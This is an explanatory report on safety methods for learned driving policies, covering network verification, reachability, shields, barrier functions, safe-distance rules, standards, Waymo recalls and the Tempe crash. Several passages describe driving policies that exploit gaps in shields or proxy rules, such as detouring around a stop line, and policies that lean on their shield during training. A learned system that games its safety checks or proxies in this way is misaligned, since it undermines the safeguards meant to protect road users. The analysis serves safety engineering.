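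Proofs are harder for networks that take camera images, because they have far more inputs. One benchmark partly avoids this by using a network to generate images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A tool can then try to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every image generated from a given range of those numbers. The proof would cover only generated images, and real ones may look different.

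*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 553 networks and a new benchmark for adaptive cruise control with one network and 50 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. Second place in the competition went to vibecheck, a tool two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

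The tools can be wrong. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples, the number rose to five. Most of the errors came from SobolBox, which estimates a network's limits from samples rather than proving them strictly. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had no errors under either rule. A developer who relies on a proof in a safety case, the written argument for release, would be wise to repeat it with a second tool.

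### Following the policy and the car together

A proof about a network covers one decision, but a collision usually results from a series of decisions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore treats systems with a neural controller as a separate problem, where the requirement applies to the machine's states. One method is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the machine could reach from a given set of starting states.

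Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 9 to 10 m/s, with 30 to 32 metres to go. A verification tool proves that the policy brakes at between 2 and 3 m/s² in all of these states. One second later, the car's speed is between 6 and 8 m/s. It has covered between 7.5 and 9 metres, so the gap is between 21 and 24.5 metres. The tool then works out how hard the policy might brake anywhere in this new range, and repeats the calculation until the car has stopped. If the gap stays above zero throughout, no state in the original range leads to a crash.

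The ranges include combinations that cannot occur, such as a gap of 24.5 metres at 8 m/s. These errors accumulate, and after several steps the calculation may include a crash that could never happen. The tools CORA and NNV reduce these errors by using geometric shapes that preserve the relationship between speed and distance.

Other drivers make the reachable set grow much faster. A car travelling at 20 m/s that might brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere from 25 to 69 metres further along the road after three seconds. A planner that had to avoid that whole stretch would hardly be able to drive, so practical proofs assume limits on what other drivers will do.

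Reachability can also guide training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a learned approximation of the set of safe states to calculate a safety cost. The driving policy must keep the expected total cost below a threshold. This constraint is much weaker than a proof of safety, because the learned set may contain errors and a low average cost still permits some dangerous moments.

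### Checking each action with a shield

A large driving policy is too complex to prove safe in all traffic, but a smaller program can check each action before the car carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield for reinforcement-learning agents. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Waymo's onboard layer for checking planned paths has a similar role.

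A shield has to intervene early enough to block any action that would make an accident unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues find the actions to block by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The surroundings can do anything that a simplified model permits, and the program calculates the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever happens.

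In the worked example, a tank holds up to 100 litres of water. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and once opened it must stay open for at least three seconds. If no water flows out during that time, the tank could gain 6 litres, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this simple system already has 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent will never break the rule as long as its surroundings behave as the model permits. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only when, under the model, that action could make a violation unavoidable. Neither proof depends on the agent's network, so the shield remains valid after retraining.

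### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Speed and distance vary continuously, and a control barrier function is often a better fit for them than a game with separate states. The designer chooses a function h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each step, the car may take only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state)

If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. The parameter γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the car may use up its margin.

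Suppose h is the gap in metres, minus 5, minus the distance the car covers in one second. A car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind another travelling at a steady 10 m/s, so h is 5. If the car behind does not brake, h falls to 3 after 0.2 seconds. With γ at 0.2, h must still be at least 4 by then, so the car has to brake at about 4.5 m/s² immediately. With γ at 0.8, it can wait 0.4 seconds before braking, but must soon brake at more than 7 m/s². If it can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it will then have no permitted action.

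*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by adding a slack term, which lets the planner violate the condition but penalizes it for doing so. The car can then take the least bad action in an emergency, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### The safe-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules that some crash searches use to assign blame, comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that no car can rule out every collision, since a car boxed in by others cannot stop them from hitting it. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision, and they cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes that others cause.

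For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B.

Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² by the rear car and 8 m/s² by the front car:

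d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

The rear car covers about 10 metres before it responds and another 55 while braking from 21 m/s. The front car covers 25 metres before it stops, so the rear car needs a gap of about 40.4 metres.

The proof relies on the front car braking harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped. The gap is smallest at the start or the end, so if it is positive at both times, the cars never touch. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the rules for driving along a lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It also derives monitors that compare simulated driving with the formal model.

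### What the safeguards cost in progress

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) measures the drawbacks of a simple shield. In a traffic simulator, a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers a car into a platoon, a group of automated vehicles driving close together. The shield blocks a lane change if the time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to hit each other at their present speeds) is below 2 seconds, and a speed change if it is below 1 second.

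The table gives the range of results over four traffic levels, all with heavy traffic in the platoon's lane. The policies were trained without a penalty for short times to collision, and the shield checked their decisions afterwards.

| Learning method, with shield | Joined the platoon | Collided | Abandoned the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 91.6–93.7% | 0.0% | 6.1–8.3% |
| Double deep Q-learning | 95.5–97.1% | 0.0% | 2.8–4.3% |
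| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 0.0–0.1% | 2.8–5.2% |

A PPO policy with the penalty in its reward and no shield succeeded in more than 97.5% of attempts and collided in less than 1%. The shielded PPO policy had fewer successes and almost no collisions. Some of the attempts it abandoned would have ended in a crash, while others would have succeeded with little time to spare. The paper also cites an earlier shielded PPO method that predicts everywhere other vehicles could reach. That method had no collisions but completed only 75 to 88% of its lane-changing tasks. The tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much a stricter safeguard lowers the success rate.

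Results for barrier functions are harder to interpret. Shu and colleagues used PPO to train a small language model to choose lane changes on a simulated highway, and a planner with barrier functions carried them out. Over 100 one-minute drives at each traffic density, the success rate was 100% in light traffic, 98% in medium traffic and 84% in heavy traffic. Average speed fell from 22.4 to 17.8 m/s. The paper's title includes the phrase "safety guarantees", but 16 of the 100 drives in heavy traffic ended in a collision or with the planner unable to find a solution.

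Some of the lost speed must come from the traffic itself. The main comparisons do not include the same policy without barrier functions, so they do not show how much those functions improved safety or slowed the car. A version with less slack drove slightly faster but succeeded less often, with a success rate of 90% on a four-lane road, compared with 97.5% for the full method. Tightening a constraint can therefore make a car less safe if the planner then cannot find a permitted action.

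### Where the guarantees stop

The safe-distance rule assumes that the car's hardware and software work without error. In the earlier example, the car must keep a gap of at least 40.4 metres. If the sensors report 41 metres when the true gap is 36, the car breaks the rule even though its measurements show that it complies. A designer can add a margin for measurement errors of known size, but no margin helps if the sensors miss a pedestrian completely, because the shield then has no distance to check.

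Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems be able to detect every object. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. In heavy rain, however, a camera and a laser scanner may both get worse, which makes joint failures much more common.

The proof also fails if its assumptions about other drivers are wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that started 40.4 metres behind hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming harder braking by the front car avoids this but requires longer gaps. In the extreme case, where the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance is 65.4 metres, and a lane of 5-metre cars could carry about 1,000 cars an hour at this speed instead of 1,600. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators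 to set these values, since they determine how much risk is accepted in return for normal traffic flow.

The rear car's own brakes have the same problem. On ice, the car may not be able to brake at the assumed 4 m/s², and the rule gives no protection unless the car detects the ice and uses a lower value. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have an equivalent limit. When the surroundings do something that the model rules out, the calculation counts the agent as having won, and the shield no longer guarantees safety from that point on.

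A formal requirement, like a reward, can be a poor proxy for safety. In a highway-merging experiment, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses closeness to other vehicles as a "local risk proxy" because collisions are rare in short simulations. Closeness is easy to measure but doesn't account for speed. A car passing 2 metres away in the next lane may be harmless, but a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² can't stop in time to avoid a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead.

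Time to collision has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the distance between cars travelling at the same speed. Two cars driving 5 metres apart at exactly the same speed will never meet, so their time to collision is infinite and the platoon shield would detect no danger. At 20 m/s, the safe-distance rule would require 40.4 metres between them.

A policy trained with a shield may learn to exploit such gaps. A shield that stopped the Tartu policy from touching a red stop line would have made its detour around the line more worthwhile. A distance rule also cannot detect a wrong goal, such as following the car ahead instead of the route.

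### When a policy relies on its shield

If a shield is active during training, the designer has to decide what reward the agent gets when the shield replaces its action. One of two options that Alshiekh and colleagues describe is to give the agent the reward that the replacement action earned. Suppose a shield at the left turn makes the car wait whenever the gap is too small. A policy that always chooses to go then earns as much as one that judges every gap correctly, because the car behaves the same way under both. Training therefore doesn't favor the careful policy, and an optimal policy can include unsafe choices.

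The second option is to penalize the agent whenever the shield overrides it. This encourages the agent to choose safe actions itself, but does not guarantee that it always will. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that under both options the shield must stay on after training.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as an advantage that a shielded agent needs to learn less about danger. In one test, an adversary tries to catch the agent on a grid, and the shield allows for the worst moves the adversary could make. The agent can then learn its task without also learning to escape by trial and error. This saves training time, but an agent that never had to learn to escape may be unable to do so if the shield fails.

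A policy that learns to rely on the shield removes much of the benefit of having two layers of protection. Suppose a policy mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000, and a shield independently misses one mistake in 1,000. Together they fail in one dangerous situation in a million. If the policy depends on the shield in every dangerous situation, they fail in one in 1,000. A sensor fault that affects both layers would have a similar effect.

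Developers can avoid this reliance by adding the shield only after training, as in the platoon and highway-merging experiments. The policy then has to learn some caution from its reward. But the shield's interventions may put the car in situations the policy never encountered in training, such as halfway through a merge that the shield has just stopped. Developers can check for both problems in simulation by running the policy with and without its shield and counting how often the shield intervenes. If that count rises after an update while the crash rate stays the same, the policy has probably become less safe and the shield is preventing the additional crashes.

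## Release decisions and the record on public roads

None of the methods covered so far can show that a driving policy is safe in all traffic, so a company that wants to release one has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. Companies usually do this in a safety case, a written argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step.

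UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. Developers choose their own claims and evidence, respond to long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and have an independent assessor check the result. After release, they must keep measuring whether the claims still hold.

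Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its car will not enter a closed freeway lane. The company simulates 3,000 lane closures, and the car stays out of every one. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, the company can be 95% confident that the car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. If the fleet passes 500 closures a day, that rate still allows an entry every two days. The estimate also holds only if the simulated closures resemble real ones, so an assessor should ask how the cones were spaced and whether any warning signs were missing.

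### Hazards in a car that works as designed

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. All three left-turn failures described in the first section fall under ISO 21448. When a car turns hastily through a gap in traffic because its reward favours doing so, its hardware is working and its software is running as trained.

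The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. Testing reveals unknown hazards, and the developer can then change the design or keep the car away from those situations. For example, the Tartu policy's detour around the red line was an unknown hazard until the team tested the policy in CARLA. Nobody can directly measure how many unknown hazards remain at release.

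ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers following it specify what their training and test data must contain, then check that the data meets the specification. It addresses training variety the most directly of the three, though UL 4600 also calls for an argument that learned components can cope with conditions unlike those in training. Neither sets a minimum number of maps or a maximum generalization gap. Dataset requirements suit imitation learning better than self-play, where variety depends on the simulator's settings.

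None of the three standards requires a specific test for a reward function, such as the break-even crash rate that Knox and colleagues calculated. Under their general requirements to identify hazards and justify design choices, a developer could still include that calculation in a safety case, and an assessor who knew about the problem could ask for it.

### Who has to approve a release

The United States has no federal approval process for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. It therefore acts mainly after a fault has appeared. States can add their own rules. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

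Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027 and to start a separate permit scheme for pilot passenger services in spring 2026.

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules scheduled a June 2026 vote on a general regulation for automated driving systems. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after release. If adopted on schedule, the regulation would take effect around January 2027 in countries that use UN approvals, so it does not yet bind manufacturers in late 2026.

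Under these rules, a vehicle is judged by how it drives and by how well the company argues that it is safe. The rules set no requirements for reward functions or the variety of training scenes, although an assessor could ask about both when reviewing a safety case.

### School buses and the December 2025 recall

Waymo's recall reports are the most detailed public record of what happens after release. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means a software update to cars it already owns. The company must also send NHTSA a report on the defect. NHTSA publishes these reports, but Waymo writes them, so the causes in them are the company's account.

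American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars also have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the path while children might still have been crossing.

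The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo decided on a fix 38 days later and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, after its Safety Board had also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The features for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, but a change to prediction made them dangerous. Evidence about an old version may therefore not apply to a new one. Testing the new prediction method alone could have shown better average accuracy and still missed the problem, because the fault was in how another part of the system used the predictions.

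NHTSA had opened an investigation in October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district eventually recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the Austin district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo gave a reassurance on 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

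That explanation does not cover the later incidents. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review.

The fix may have had some effect even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix included about nine months of school. If there had been ten incidents before the fix and 15 afterwards, the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. But the fix was meant to keep cars stopped until the bus had finished, so the remaining violations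 would still need explaining even if the rate had fallen.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

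Five human-driven cars also passed the same bus. The car's software had cautiously stopped the car and requested guidance, but it then relied on a wrong answer from a person. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause. Still, it shows that a count of violations can mix software faults with faults in the remote-assistance service, and a safety case has to cover both.

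### Closed freeway lanes, three fixes and eleven more entries

A second series of failures began on freeways in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes intended to help its cars detect closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to issue a recall.

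NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the entries into construction zones to cars that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognize the zone. Fixing the first fault requires changing how the car ranks hazards, while fixing the second requires better perception. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many cars had each fault.

The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and allow more remote assistance. According to the amended NHTSA report, the software update took place from 16 to 29 June and the cars returned to freeways on 25 June.

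The problem came back in the autumn, when cars entered closed freeway lanes on eight occasions between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the recall filing that Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. More entries followed each of the changes Waymo made in April, June and November.

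California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the incidents behind the decision involved a police rolling roadblock rather than cones. A patrol car was weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back, and a Waymo car tried to overtake it. By 18 November, the company had suspended freeway driving nationwide. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that human drivers who have never seen a rolling roadblock usually work out that they should stay behind the police car.

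Of the 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones that the filings describe, 15 happened on just three days. All the cars run nearly the same software, so if one wrongly enters a closure, others are likely to do the same. The formula for deaths per mile assumes that failures are independent. When failures cluster, a month without any is weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests, because the fleet may not have met an arrangement of cones that the software handles badly.

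### Hand signals, and which numbers are right

Waymo filed a further recall in November over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. In the collision that led to it, the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car apparently had no way to keep following an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it, a flaw that would not have appeared in a test that showed it one clear signal at a time.

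News reports differ on the dates and sizes of the 2026 recalls, partly because each filing has several dates. For the June recall, NHTSA (2026) gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report, but the published form has a submission date of 17 June and the amended version has one of 2 July. Waymo filed both November recalls on Thursday 19 November, although many stories appeared on Friday or later.

The vehicle counts differ for a similar reason. The Machine Record notes a press report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the June filing, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. Rivers gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls, which also cover the sixth generation.

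| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Update completed 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 12 June 2026, amended 2 July | 3,871 | 13 entries | Update completed 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries | Freeway driving suspended, permanent fix pending |
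| Hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision described | Update completed 6 November 2026 |

The word "recall" reveals little about a release decision, as the dates in the last column show. Waymo had finished updating its cars before it filed two of the four recalls. For the closed lanes, the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

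Waymo's cars have also driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, and there is strong evidence that they crash less often than human drivers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, a team of Waymo safety researchers, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and adjusted the human rates for unreported injuries.

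Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death were 85% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Rivers cites a newer figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, but this is Waymo's own claim.

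The peer-reviewed comparison provides little information about the faults behind the recalls. Its mileage ends seven months before the software release that affected school buses and ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. It also counts only crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions from passing school buses or entering closed lanes, so those incidents would not have changed the results even if the mileage had included them.

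A car can therefore have a very good crash record and still repeatedly do something dangerous. If a child steps out from behind a bus once in every several thousand illegal passes, a fleet could commit dozens of violations without hurting anyone. Regulators can treat the violations as an early warning, much as a search for failures uses near-misses to find crashes, rather than wait until enough children have been hit to change the injury rate.

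A Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records the start of the agency's investigation. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has connected the crash to the school-bus defect, and a single crash is too little evidence to change an estimate based on tens of millions of miles.

### Reading the causes for signs of a bad reward

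The recall reports contain phrases that could describe a badly weighted reward. In the school-bus incidents, the car prioritized clearing the way for the bus over waiting for it, and on the freeway it prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone. A reward that penalized passing a bus too lightly, or blocking one too heavily, would produce the school-bus behaviour.

But several other mechanisms could also produce this behavior. An engineer might have written the priority as an explicit rule, or the policy might have learned it from recordings of human drivers. The car might also have had sensible priorities but been wrong about the facts. Waymo's explanation for the school bus incidents is partly of this kind, because after a change to the prediction software, the cars wrongly concluded that they were in the way and began passing buses.

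Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning, but its filings do not mention rewards, training data or any learning method. Scoring a bad drive and the intended drive with the reward function would show whether the reward was at fault, but only Waymo can do this because it has not published the function.

The evidence for overfitting is also incomplete. A policy would plausibly have trouble with rare situations such as rolling roadblocks, unusual cone layouts and hidden police officers if its training contained few examples of them. But a missing entry in a map of planned roadworks could have sent a car up the same closed ramp. In the May 2026 recall over flooded roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had detected the hazard,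 so a failure to recognize something unfamiliar cannot be the whole explanation.

The incidents are better evidence about Waymo's tests and safeguards. Waymo reports that its Critic examines millions of miles of road driving each week and tens of billions in simulation, and that its onboard layer checks every proposed path against traffic laws. Cars still passed stopped buses and entered closed lanes. The filings contain no account of what the layer did in those cases. It may have received the same mistaken description of the scene as the planner, in which case both would have treated a path into a closed lane as legal.

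### What investigators found in Tempe

The NTSB's 2019 report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a full investigation can separate these explanations. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and could have stopped in a quarter of that distance. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

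When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms had been making the car brake hard. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off while the automated system was in control, and relied on the operator to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone.

The delay prioritized avoiding needless braking over avoiding a collision, much as a small crash penalty does in a reward function. But engineers had written this priority by hand, and none of the faults the NTSB identified involved a reward function. Someone who knew only that the car had failed to brake for a pedestrian could have wrongly blamed its training.

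The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. A safety case for those tests would have had to show evidence that the operator would take over in time. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.
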